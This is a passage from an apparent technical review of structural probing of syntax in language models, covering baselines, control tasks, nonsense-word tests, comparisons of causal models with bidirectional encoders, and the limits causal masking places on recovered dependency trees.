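Linking neighbouring words is a much stronger baseline, with a UUAS of 48.9 on Hewitt and Manning's data. A probe that beats it has recovered more than the order of the words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* uses a variant that adds random noise to the linear distance between words and takes the result as the predicted distance. Small noise gives the same tree as linking neighbours, but larger noise can introduce longer links and will usually lower the score, so the size of the noise should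 be reported with the result.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used a more elaborate baseline, which they called the majority tree. For each sentence length, they counted how often each pair of positions was linked in the training trees, then built the tree with the highest total count. For sentences longer than 40 words, where data was sparse, they linked neighbours. The majority tree ignores the words, but it captures regularities such as where English tends to put the main verb. It can score well on these regularities alone, because a 5-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees and some are far more common than others. A model whose probe beats the majority tree must supply information about the particular sentence beyond its length.

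Fitting the probe to the vectors at layer 0, before any attention, measures how much it can learn from individual words. These vectors include the word's position in GPT-2 but not in GPT-J, so comparing each model's gain over its own layer 0 would favor GPT-J. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also used a baseline that avoids this problem. They joined each word's 300-dimensional FastText vector, which is the same in every context, to BERT's 768-dimensional vector for the word's position. Using this same baseline for every model would make the gains of GPT-2 and GPT-J comparable.

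### Raw activations and untrained models

Another baseline sets B aside and measures distances between the hidden states themselves:

d(i,j) = ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The gap between this score and the probe's shows how much the trained map contributes, but not whether that contribution comes from structure in the model or from what B learned from the treebank. Raw distances can also score poorly for reasons unrelated to syntax, such as a few coordinates with very large values, so beating them is a modest achievement.

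The baseline is more useful for finding links that do not test the probe. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained probes did better than raw activations overall, but not on links whose head lay ten steps below the root, or on the link between the innermost subject and verb in sentences such as "The cat that the fox chases moves". That subject and verb, here "fox" and "chases", are adjacent, and raw distances link them as reliably as the trained probes do.

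An untrained model tests whether the architecture alone can produce the score. Hewitt and Manning's untrained recurrent layer served this purpose and scored 59.8. The equivalent for a causal model has the same architecture, tokenizer and mask, but random weights. Its score could be well above zero, because random attention blends each token with those before it. The blend of the first 20 tokens is nearly the same as the blend of the first 21, so neighbouring words could have similar vectors, and a probe could use that similarity to recover many of the links between neighbours.

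None of the three replications in the table of settings includes an untrained causal model. Their scores can be compared with word order, and in one case with raw activations, but cannot be used to determine how much of the result comes from pretraining. Adding an untrained baseline takes one run of the existing code per random initialisation, ideally with several initialisations, since a single one may be unrepresentative.

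### A model pretrained on shuffled sentences

Vigneaux and colleagues tested whether a model could produce the trees simply by learning which words occur in the same sentences. They fitted their probe to RoBERTa-Shuffle-n1, a version of the encoder RoBERTa pretrained on sentences with randomised word order. The probe's UUAS on the development set ranged only from 0.084 to 0.093 across the 13 checkpoints, compared with a peak of 0.815 for BERT-base.

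Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the shuffled model does not recover dependency trees at any depth, and that the patterns they found in BERT do not come from the scoring method or the treebank. If the result is sound, it also shows that 800,466 training links are not enough for a rank-64 probe to build respectable trees from arbitrary vectors.

However, the score is suspiciously low. Their development set has about 21 words and 20 scored links per sentence, so random trees would score about 9.5%. The shuffled model is therefore at chance, even at the first checkpoint, which contains word and position vectors. Shuffled pretraining removes information about word order, but the model still has to distinguish words, and word identity alone should score above chance. Hewitt and Manning's probe reached 26.8% on ELMo's layer 0, which contains neither context nor position.

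Part of the gap might arise because ELMo builds its layer-0 vectors from spelling and because Hewitt and Manning used a full-rank probe. A fault in token alignment or vector extraction could also reduce a score to chance. Fitting the probe to ordinary RoBERTa's embeddings with the same code would help separate these explanations. If those embeddings also scored about 9%, the cause would be the procedure, not the shuffled pretraining. Without that test, the 72-point gap between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks. It also applies only to encoders, since Vigneaux and colleagues tested no causal model pretrained on shuffled text.

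### Control tasks and selectivity

Baselines change the vectors and keep the trees. Control tasks do the reverse: they keep the vectors and replace the labels with ones that have no linguistic meaning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced them to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising words. For part-of-speech tagging, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure in two steps:

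1. Give each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag.
2. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word has that word's tag.

A control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "walk" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can predict these tags only by learning each word's tag separately. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% accuracy on real tags and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, and its high accuracy is weak evidence of what the language model encodes.

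Hewitt and Liang built control tasks for part-of-speech tagging and for predicting dependency links, and found that popular probes on ELMo were not selective. In tagging, they found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but those on the second layer were substantially more selective.

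Agarwal and colleagues cite the result for linear and bilinear probes in support of their own. The result is reassuring because a structural probe is also a linear map, but it comes from a different task and model. A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions gives a linear probe more room to separate individual words than ELMo's did, so selectivity could fall as models get wider. Some of a larger model's gain in UUAS might then come from easier memorisation. None of the three replications in the table of settings measures selectivity for its structural probe. Agarwal and colleagues train a control probe on distances between words in the GloVe embedding model, but they use it to test what predicts a model's grammatical behaviour.

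Researchers have run control tasks on causal models for other questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes to hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict which states would succeed in a patching experiment. Success was more common at early positions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The first control gave each position one random label, shared by all its states, and the second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which chance is 0.5.

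A researcher could adapt the second control to structural probes by giving each training sentence the tree of another sentence with the same number of words. This preserves everything that sentence length and word position predict about the tree, but breaks the tree's connection to the particular words. A probe trained on these trees should do no better than the majority tree when scored against the correct ones. To test memorisation of words more directly, the researcher could assign every distinct word to a random point in one large, fixed tree and use the distances between those points as training targets. Selectivity would be the probe's distance correlation on the real trees minus its distance correlation on these targets.

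*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes what selectivity measures, objecting that control tasks are too unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. Low control accuracy therefore shows that a probe memorises words poorly, but doesn't show whether it can learn context-dependent patterns from the training labels.

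*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its prompting method reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word, and a language model's vectors normally identify the word, so part of the information needed for the control task comes from the model.

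*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, based on how compactly the labels can be encoded using the model's vectors. For a structural probe, selectivity is still an easy check for memorisation, but a probe with high selectivity could still have learned the task itself in some other way.

### The nonsense-word test

A probe may also rely on meaning. In "the dog chased the ball", knowing that dogs chase and balls get chased is a strong hint about which words belong together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested this with Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem. They took invented words that look plausible in English and added regular endings by rule, such as the plural "-s" and the "-ing" of verbs. This gave 1,361 distinct words, or 2,377 if a word is counted once for each grammatical type it could have. They then replaced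 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the UD-EWT test set with these words, matching grammatical type. The sentences kept their original trees and most of their function words, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have scored the same on both versions.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on representations of ordinary sentences from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on both sets. They scored the standard structural probe by the correlation between true and predicted distances. The perceptron probe has the same parameters but is trained to produce a correct spanning tree instead of accurate distances, and they scored it by UUAS.

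All the scores fell. The perceptron probe's UUAS dropped by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but the probe still beat every baseline, and BERT kept a 20.4-point lead over the FastText-and-position vectors. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority tree in distance correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 had the lowest correlation, 0.580, which was slightly below the 0.584 from linking neighbouring words.

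GPT-2 scored lowest, which suggests that the structural probe finds no more syntax in this causal model than word order provides once the words lose their meaning. But the score cannot be put down to GPT-2's syntax alone, because the way Hall Maudslay and Cotterell handled split words put the model at a disadvantage. When a tokenizer split a word, they used the vector of its first piece. In GPT-2, unlike BERT and RoBERTa, that vector cannot reflect the rest of the word. If the tokenizer split an invented verb before its "-ing", the verb's vector contained no trace of the ending that marked it as a verb. Invented words are especially likely to be split, so the problem would affect the nonsense sentences more than the ordinary ones.

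Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not claim that any of the models lacks syntax. The drop may reflect a weakness of the probes, which were trained on real words and then tested on vectors unlike any in their training data. A fairer test would also train the probe on nonsense sentences, but the researchers did not have enough invented words for that. Their results do show that a probe's score on ordinary text depends partly on word meaning, so one model's lead of a few points over another could reflect better representations of meaning.

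None of the three replications in the table of settings repeats the nonsense-sentence test on newer causal models. The nearest evidence comes from *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, which found that accuracy depended little on how predictable the linked words were. The paper suggests that probes should therefore cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deeply nested links. But an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and grammatical uses, which an invented word lacks. A repeat on Llama or Mistral could use the existing nonsense sentences, provided that it represented each split word by its last token or the average of its tokens. It should also report UUAS for the structural probe, since Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave only the distance correlation.

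## How causal models score against bidirectional encoders

Vigneaux and colleagues made the most like-for-like comparison, fitting rank-64 probes to two causal models and three bidirectional encoders using the same Penn Treebank trees, word alignment and training settings. BERT-base scored highest. Both causal models scored below it but above ModernBERT-base, the newest encoder.

| Model | Type | Layers | Hidden-state width | Checkpoints probed | Peak development UUAS |
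|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | 12 | 768 | 26 | 0.815 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Encoder | 12 | 768 | 13 | 0.788 |
| GPT-J-6B | Causal | 28 | 4,096 | 29 | 0.783 |
| GPT-2-base | Causal | 12 | 768 | 26 | 0.776 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 22 | 768 | 46 | 0.762 |

The models' scores span 5.3 points, which is small compared with their gains over a simple baseline. Linking each word to the next recovered about 49% of the syntactic links in Hewitt and Manning's newspaper data, and even the ModernBERT probe scores about 27 points higher than that.

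### Architecture does not order the five models

BERT-base leads GPT-J by 3.2 points and GPT-2 by 3.9, or about 1,080 and 1,310 of the 33,686 development links. But the encoders differ from one another by more than either gap. The three encoders average 78.8%, against 78.0% for the two causal models. Without BERT, the encoder average falls to 77.5%, slightly below the causal models. Using BERT as the only encoder would therefore suggest a clear advantage for bidirectional models, while using only ModernBERT would suggest the opposite.

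BERT-base and GPT-2-base are the most similar pair of bidirectional and causal models. Both have 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and learned position vectors added at the input. Vigneaux and colleagues probed both at 26 checkpoints, and both peaked at checkpoint 16. Neither probe size nor the number of checkpoints can therefore explain the 3.9-point gap. The causal mask might explain it, but so might differences in training text, tokenizer or training objective.

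The ranking also matches where each model applies normalisation, a design choice unrelated to the mask. The top two models, BERT and DeBERTa, normalise the running vector after each step. The other three, GPT-J, GPT-2 and ModernBERT, normalise only the copy that enters the next step. This could easily be chance, since a random ranking of five models would put those two on top one time in ten. If the pattern is real, it probably comes from how normalisation affects the language model's training, because normalising GPT-2's vectors just before probing barely changed its score.

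Each figure in the table rests on a single probe run, which Vigneaux and colleagues list as a limitation. A repeat could plausibly swap the ranks of DeBERTa and GPT-J, which are 0.5 points apart, or of GPT-J and GPT-2, which are 0.7 apart. DeBERTa's score may also be slightly low because Vigneaux and colleagues probed it only at the embeddings and layer outputs, while BERT, GPT-2 and ModernBERT all peaked after an attention step. BERT's lead over the causal models is probably large enough to survive a repeat, but only repeated runs can confirm that. Training three to five probes per model at the best checkpoint would take little compute.

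### Labelled and directed links

Diego-Simón and colleagues found a wider gap using a stricter score. Their polar probe is a linear map in which distance shows whether two words are linked, and direction shows the link's label and which word is the head. They could therefore report LAS, which counts a link only if its direction and label are also right. On the UD-EWT test set, each model peaked at layer 16:

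| Model | Type | Test LAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Encoder | 70.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Causal | 62.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Causal | 60.6 |

BERT-large scores 7.3 and 9.6 points higher with about a twentieth of the parameters. Diego-Simón and colleagues conclude that the polar probe works best with models trained to fill in masked words, and note that Eisape and colleagues reported the same for the structural probe.

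LAS and UUAS are related in a way that helps to interpret the gap. Let a be the share of recovered links that also have the right direction and label. Then

LAS = UUAS × a

If two models' probes gave the right direction and label to the same share of their correct undirected edges, the gap between the models would be smaller in LAS than in UUAS. With a share of 85%, a 4-point gap in UUAS becomes a 3.4-point gap in LAS. Llama-2 trails BERT-large by 7.3 points in LAS on this treebank, so either it trails by more than that in UUAS, or its probe also makes more mistakes with directions and labels.

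Modest shortfalls in both finding links and assigning their direction and label would be enough to produce the LAS gap. As an invented example, suppose the probe on BERT-large found 80% of the links and got the direction and label right for 88% of those, while the probe on Llama-2 found 76% and got 83% of those right. Their LAS figures would be 70.4 and 63.1, close to the real ones. Replications should report UUAS alongside LAS for every model to show how much of the gap comes from each source.

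Other differences between the two studies could also widen the gap. Diego-Simón and colleagues used BERT-large instead of BERT-base, and a different treebank and annotation scheme. Kulmizev and colleagues measured the effect of the annotation scheme only on BERT and ELMo, so we can't tell whether causal models' scores would change by the same amount.

The smaller treebank may matter too, since its training set has only about 180,000 words. The polar probe worked best on Llama-2 with 128 output dimensions. At that size it has 524,288 parameters on Llama-2 and 131,072 on BERT-large, whose hidden states are a quarter as wide. A probe with more parameters than there are training words can overfit more easily, which would lower the causal models' test scores. Comparing training and test LAS for each model would show whether this happens.

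Because of these problems, GPT-J's 78.3% UUAS and Llama-2's 62.9% LAS do not show that GPT-J encodes syntax better, or that causal models became worse at it between 2021 and 2023. In both studies, a BERT model scores higher than every causal model under the same procedure. But Diego-Simón and colleagues give a LAS figure for only one encoder, BERT-large, so their result cannot show whether bidirectional models in general have an advantage or only BERT does, and the five-model table suggests that this distinction matters.

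Diego-Simón and colleagues describe Mistral and Llama-2 as reading all the words simultaneously and building representations that depend on the whole sequence. This could also mislead readers, because it is true of BERT but not of causal models like these.

### A wider range of linguistic tasks

Causal models also trail encoders on tasks that do not involve recovering a tree. For *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) collected 208 datasets on word structure, syntax, meaning, reasoning and discourse, and trained a linear classifier on each dataset for each of 59 language models. They calculated each model's mean winning rate, the share of comparisons in which it outscored another model.

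Waldis and colleagues compared five encoders and six causal models with up to 220 million parameters. The encoders won 52% of their comparisons and the causal models won 21%, with the clearest gap in word structure and syntax. If these eleven models had been compared only with each other, their win rates would average about 50%, so the figures must include comparisons with other models.

A winning rate measures how often a model scores higher, but not by how much. If one of two models scored 0.1 points higher on every dataset, its winning rate would be 100% and the other's would be 0%. The 31-point gap between encoders and causal models therefore cannot be compared with a gap of 3 or 4 points in UUAS.

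The Holmes tasks also differ from tree recovery. For part-of-speech tagging, a classifier predicts a word's tag from its hidden state. For other tasks, it uses the average over a phrase or a whole sentence. Even on dependency datasets, the classifier only has to choose a label for each example. With a structural probe, one misplaced word can break several links in the spanning tree. A model could therefore do well on Holmes but badly on tree recovery, or the reverse. For example, the hidden state of "cat" might clearly encode that it is a noun without being near the hidden state of its verb.

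Waldis and colleagues suggest that causal models do worse because the context available to a word depends on its position in the sentence. The word "the" has much more context in the middle of a sentence than at the start, where it has none, so the same common word gets less consistent vectors. To check this, they measured tagging accuracy for the 20 most common tokens. BERT and RoBERTa had higher median accuracy than GPT-2 and varied less from token to token. Pythia with 12 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 70 billion did better than GPT-2 but worse than the encoders.

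If the explanation is right, it applies to structural probes too, since they use one matrix for every word, whatever its position. But Holmes uses only the last layer, which probably puts causal models at an extra disadvantage. A causal model's last layer is trained to predict the next word, so it may have discarded information about the current one, whereas BERT's is trained to predict the word at its own position. Studies that search all layers avoid this problem, and structural-probe scores usually peak near the middle of a model, as Agarwal and colleagues found. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer captures only part of what a model encodes. Their result is good evidence that linear classifiers extract less from the final states of small causal models, but weaker evidence about trees in the middle layers.

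Holmes is stronger than the tree comparisons in one respect, because Waldis and colleagues trained every classifier five times with different random seeds. Scores varied by an average of 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Structural probes may vary less, since they train on far more examples than many of the Holmes classifiers. But if they varied as much, the order of DeBERTa, GPT-J, GPT-2 and ModernBERT would be mostly noise.

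### What else differs between the models

Every comparison above changes more than the direction of attention. The training text is probably the hardest difference to remove. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, GPT-2 on web pages, and GPT-J on the Pile, a mixture that includes code and scientific papers. A model trained on more edited prose may have better vectors for the newspaper sentences in the Penn Treebank. ModernBERT's training data is not public, but Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built an open version of its recipe in *Seq vs Seq*, with code making up 15.5% of the main training phase and news articles 0.4%. If ModernBERT's mixture is similar, that could partly explain its low score.

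The training objective varies even among encoders. BERT and ModernBERT learned to predict hidden words, while DeBERTa-v3 learned to detect words that another model had replaced. Causal models learn to predict the next word with an attention mask that blocks later words, so an ordinary comparison with encoders cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the mask.

Tokenizers differ in how many words they split. Vigneaux and colleagues average the vectors of a split word's pieces, which probably makes the probe miss some syntactic links in the causal models.

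Wider hidden states give the probe more parameters. These may help GPT-J on the Penn Treebank, which has a larger training set, but could cause overfitting and hurt Llama-2 and Mistral on the smaller UD-EWT.

Several of these differences vary with a model's age. In the five-model table, BERT, the oldest model, scores highest, and ModernBERT, the newest, scores lowest. Newer models usually train on more text, with more code and longer documents, and any of these could change how they arrange word vectors. BERT might also score higher because Hewitt and Manning developed the method on ELMo and BERT, and later studies mostly kept their choices.

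Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, would add another difference. The causal models in both tree comparisons are base models, which have not had this training. In Holmes, the chat versions of Llama-2 had winning rates on syntax 5% to 13% above their base versions, though some other tuned models scored below their base versions. A replication that uses a chat model should therefore also probe its base version.

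### Newer causal models

Agarwal and colleagues fitted structural probes to 21 causal models, including the more recent Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma, Gemma 2 and OLMo. They plot UUAS by layer for only a sample of these models, since their main question was whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour. Their trees, probe rank and treatment of embeddings all differ from those of Vigneaux and colleagues, so their results cannot be added to the five-model table or used to place Llama 3 between BERT and ModernBERT.

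Their study could still support a broad comparison using a single procedure, because it also covers seven encoders (three sizes of ELECTRA, two of RoBERTa and two of DeBERTa v2). Adding BERT, which the study leaves out, would show whether its lead holds against many more models. The researchers would also have to train the probes without subtracting the word embedding, because that step affects encoders and causal models differently.

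Their list does not include Qwen. The work on gated tree cross-attention probed a Qwen model but did not compare it with an encoder. The newest causal models scored alongside an encoder in the two tree comparisons so far are Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, both from 2023.

### Pairs of models with the same training

A fair test requires an encoder and a causal model that are otherwise as similar as possible. Weller and colleagues built such pairs in their Ettin suite, with models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same number of layers, width and training data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ in whether attention is bidirectional or causal, and in whether the model predicts masked words or the next word.

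On conventional tasks, the two types of model in each pair have different strengths. An encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, while a causal model with 400 million parameters scored 88.2. Causal models did better on text generation tasks. Neither result measures syntax directly, but both show that the type of model matters when the training data is the same.

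A limited search found no structural-probe results for the Ettin pairs. The closest evidence is *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), which includes four of the pairs in its tests of paired-focus constructions, such as the "not to mention" of its title. Average scores on its syntactic test suite were:

| Parameters | Encoder | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
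| 68 million | 92.9 | 96.3 |
| 150 million | 94.8 | 97.1 |
| 400 million | 90.0 | 98.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.9 | 91.1 |

The causal model scored higher at three of the four sizes, the reverse of the pattern in Holmes. The tests cover one narrow family of constructions and do not measure whether a dependency tree can be recovered from hidden states, but the results are a reason not to assume that the encoder in an Ettin pair would score higher on UUAS.

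The pair with 150 million parameters would be a good place to start. Both models have 22 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, like ModernBERT-base, so the probes would be the same size. The models also share a tokenizer, so they split words in the same places, although averaging the pieces of each word would still put the causal model at a disadvantage. Running Vigneaux and colleagues' procedure on this pair, with several probes per layer, would give a gap that training data, width and age could not explain. A gap of about 4 points in the encoder's favour would suggest that BERT's lead over GPT-2 comes largely from being a bidirectional encoder. A gap near zero would point to the training data or some other feature of BERT.

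The paired Ettin models train on the same amount of text, but the causal model makes more predictions. It makes one at every token, while the encoder predicts only the masked tokens, which are 30% of the text for most of training and 15% in the final phase. Over 2 trillion tokens, that comes to about 0.6 trillion predictions for the encoder and 2 trillion for the causal model. Weller and colleagues saved a copy of each model every 8.5 billion tokens, so a researcher could compare the pair both after the same amount of text and after the same number of predictions.

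Even a matched causal model and encoder differ in both attention mask and training objective. Weller and colleagues also converted trained causal models into encoders by training them to predict masked tokens for another 50 billion tokens. On MNLI, the converted models scored close to the original causal models and well below the models trained as encoders from the start. Probing a causal model before and after conversion would show whether its trees improve once its hidden states can use later words. A rise to the encoder's level would suggest that lack of access to later words had been the main limit, though the new objective could also have contributed. If the score hardly changed, 50 billion tokens might be too few for the model to learn to use those words.

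## What causal masking hides from the probe

When two sentences begin with the same words, a causal model gives those words identical hidden states in both. For a few such pairs, no structural probe can score perfectly on both sentences. For most sentences, this only makes the task harder, and the added difficulty should affect particular kinds of syntactic link.

### Two sentences with the same opening

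Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, discuss "The old man the boat", a classic garden-path sentence. Readers first take "man" as a noun, then have to reinterpret it as a verb: old people crew the boat. Compare a plural version of that sentence with an ordinary one:

| Sentence | True links among the first three words |
|---|---|
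| The old man the boats | the–old, old–man |
| The old man sleeps | the–man, old–man |

The following argument is a derivation from the definitions of the mask and the spanning tree, not an experimental result.

1. Because of the mask, "The", "old" and "man" have the same hidden states in both sentences, at every layer.
2. A structural probe computes a distance from two hidden states and nothing else, so it predicts the same three distances in both sentences.
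3. The longest of these three distances cannot be a link in the minimum spanning tree. If it were, removing it would split the tree in two, and one of the two shorter links would rejoin the parts at a lower total.
4. If the–old is the longest, the probe misses a true link in the first sentence. If the–man is the longest, it misses one in the second. If old–man is the longest, it misses one in both.

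Ignoring ties, every probe therefore misses at least one link across the two sentences. They have seven true links in total, so the best possible UUAS for the pair is 6/7, or 86%. A higher rank, a non-linear map or a curved space would not raise this limit, because the argument doesn't depend on how the probe turns two vectors into a distance. The argument does not apply to bidirectional encoders such as BERT.

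Such sentences are rare. A probe that always treats "man" as a noun here will almost always be right, so this limit can explain very little of the few-point gap between GPT-2 and BERT on newspaper text.

### What later words can repair

A later word can remove a link between two earlier words from the spanning tree, but it can't add one. If the tree over the earlier words doesn't link two of them directly, a chain of shorter links already joins them. That chain is still available when the sentence is complete, so the full tree doesn't link them directly either.

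This gives a general test for any two sentences with the same opening. If the true links among the shared words, combined from both sentences, form a loop, a causal model's probe must make at least one mistake. "She put the book on the shelf" and "She put the book on the shelf into her bag" produce a loop because "put" and "book" are linked in both, while "on" is linked to "put" in the first and to "book" in the second. The earlier pair, "The cat chases the mouse" and "The cat food spilled", can't produce one because the sentences share only their first two words.

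Zhou and colleagues also give examples of three well-studied types of garden path. In each, "remained" is the word that rules out the first reading:

| Example | What has to change among the earlier words |
|---|---|
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The link found–lamb has to go |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | The link attacked–lamb has to go |
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | Nothing, except the direction of girl–fed |

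The first two can be repaired. To break the link between "found" and "lamb", the probe has to place "remained" closer to both words than they are to each other. The third sentence means that the girl who was fed the lamb remained calm. Its first five words have the same undirected links and tree distances under either reading. Human readers slow down most on this type, as Zhou and colleagues note, but it poses no difficulty for a causal model's distance probe until "remained" arrives. It would be difficult for a depth probe, because "fed" is the root if the girl does the feeding and two links below the root if she is the one fed.

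Noun compounds are a much more common source of repairs. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) give the example "This is the honey", which may or may not continue with "bee". If it doesn't, "honey" is the head of the other three words. If it does, all four words depend on "bee", so three existing links have to change at once. In the newspaper training set of Vigneaux and colleagues, about 9% of the links join a noun to a noun that modifies it.

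Madureira and colleagues measured how BERT's hidden states change in such cases by feeding it a sentence one word at a time and recomputing every vector after each word. With 281 noun compounds, adding the second noun changed the vectors of all the earlier words, the first noun's most. In GPT-2 those earlier vectors can't change, so the whole correction has to be encoded in the vector for "bee" alone.

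### Heads that come after their dependents

Most sentences don't need repairs of this kind, but the mask still affects how a model can arrange its vectors. In "the mouse", the vector for "the" can't depend on the noun, so the model can produce a correct link only by giving "mouse" a vector that the probe maps close to "the". In BERT, both vectors can reflect the pairing.

For a single link, it should make little difference whether the head or the dependent comes second, because the second word's hidden state can draw on both. Order matters when a head has several dependents. A word has only one head, so a dependent that follows its head has to be placed near just one earlier word for that link, while a head that follows its dependents may have to be placed near several at once. In "the three old boats", the probe has to map "boats" near "the", "three" and "old", which should already be further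 from each other than each will be from "boats". The model therefore has to represent "the" and "old" in a way that lets the probe place them apart before the noun that links them appears. English word order makes this easier, since an adjective after "the" usually means that a noun is coming.

Moving from a bidirectional encoder to a causal model should therefore reduce accuracy more on relations whose head comes after the dependent. In English these usually include determiners, adjectives, subjects, auxiliaries, possessives and the first nouns of compounds. Together they account for about 41% of the links in the newspaper training set, so even a modest drop in accuracy on them would lower UUAS noticeably.

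Vigneaux and colleagues plot scores by relation for GPT-2, GPT-J and three encoders, but they don't separate links by the side the head is on. The results they describe give the prediction little support. Subjects usually come before their verb and objects after it, so subjects should score lower than objects in the causal models. Instead, the scores for the two relations are close in GPT-2 and GPT-J, as they are in BERT.

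Their regression is less informative. It predicts a relation's score from the length of its links and the variety of its head words, but not from the direction of the links. It explains about 74% of the variation between relations for BERT and GPT-2 and 75% for GPT-J, so it shows no sign of an extra factor in causal models. However, many relations in which the head comes later are short, so length could absorb an effect of direction. If causal masking lowered scores most for short links, scores would fall less steeply with length in causal models. They do fall less steeply, with a coefficient of −0.252 for BERT, −0.218 for GPT-2 and −0.193 for GPT-J. But ModernBERT, which has no causal mask, has a coefficient of −0.216, so the mask may not be the cause.

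A direct test would use links of the same length and compare two differences:

(BERT − GPT-2 on head-later links) − (BERT − GPT-2 on head-earlier links)

where each term is a UUAS. A clearly positive result would support the prediction. Relations that occur in both orders, such as an adverb before or after its verb, would make the best test, because the type of relation would stay the same. Vigneaux and colleagues have released their code and data, so this needs no new language-model experiments beyond fitting the probes again.

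The closest existing test uses parsers that researchers trained for the task, not structural probes. Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing*, built parsers that work strictly from left to right, on top of two causal language models (BLOOM-560M and mGPT) and a recurrent network. One design labels each word with the location of its head. Another labels words with brackets, which a later word's brackets can match, so no label has to identify a word that hasn't arrived. The researchers also let some parsers wait for one or two extra words before choosing a label. Their best UAS scores on the English web treebank were:

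| Label design | No extra words | One | Two | Bidirectional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the head | 61.5 | 81.9 | 85.6 | 90.1 |
| Brackets | 74.7 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 91.6 |

Without extra words, the parsers that had to locate each head did badly mainly on links whose head came later in the sentence, as predicted. This result is only partly relevant to structural probes, because a structural probe compares two vectors after the model has read both words and never has to identify a word that hasn't appeared yet. The bracket design is the closer analogy, and parsers using it did less badly without extra words.

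The bracket scores also show how much the next word matters. One extra word raised UAS by 13.4 points, and a second added only 0.6. Madureira and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT. In sentences without a garden path, the next word moved a word's final-layer vector by an average cosine distance of 0.34 to 0.39, depending on the sentence type, while the word after that moved it by only 0.09 to 0.12. If causal models lose links because of the mask, most of the missing information may be in the next word.

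### The structural probe on GPT-2

Eisape and colleagues asked how a model with fixed vectors could produce good trees. They first fitted Hewitt and Manning's probe to every layer of GPT-2 and plotted UUAS and distance correlation. The only score they give in the text is a distance correlation of 0.85 for GPT-2 XL, the same as for BERT-base. From this and the plots, they conclude that GPT-2 recovers trees almost as well as bidirectional models of similar size.

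Their example doesn't support the claim about size. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and BERT-base about 110 million, so the causal model needed roughly 14 times as many parameters to match BERT-base. Models with the same distance correlation can also still differ in UUAS.

They then looked at "even though the band left the party", which can continue in two ways. If the next words begin a new main clause, "the party" is the object of "left". If the next word is "went", as in "the party went on", "the party" is the subject of "went". Before "went" appeared, the probe linked "party" to "left". The vector for "went" was closer to "party" than the vector for "left" was, and the spanning tree changed to the correct one although no earlier vector had moved. For the tree to drop the link between "party" and "left", "went" must also be closer to "left", or to another word that stays connected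 to "left", than "party" is to "left".

Eisape and colleagues propose that GPT-2's vectors preserve some uncertainty about the parse, which the model can use when it processes later words. Consistent with this, *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) found that distances between hidden states reveal possible garden paths that never materialise, even when the model's next-word probabilities do not. Madureira and colleagues compared GPT-2's vectors for ambiguous sentences with its vectors for versions in which an extra word ruled out the ambiguity in advance. The vectors differed in the middle layers but were almost the same in the last one, so a probe fitted only to the last layer could miss whatever uncertainty the model keeps.

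### Probes for unfinished parses

A spanning tree has to connect every word, even if a word's head has not arrived yet. After "the dog bit the", it must attach the second "the" to something. The distance probe also gives one tree, with no probabilities for the alternatives. To avoid both problems, Eisape and colleagues built probes that predict the steps of a parser. The parser keeps a stack of words that still need links, and at each step it either takes in the next word or links the top two items on the stack. For "the dog bit the vet", leaving out the root marker and full stop, the steps are:

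1. Take in "the" and "dog". Link them with "dog" as head, which leaves "dog" on the stack.
2. Take in "bit". Link "dog" to it as a dependent, which leaves "bit".
3. Take in "the" and "vet". Link them with "vet" as head, which leaves "bit" and "vet".
4. Link "vet" to "bit" as a dependent.

A word whose head comes later stays on the stack until then. Eisape and colleagues trained three probes to choose the parsing steps, using Penn Treebank parses without crossing links.

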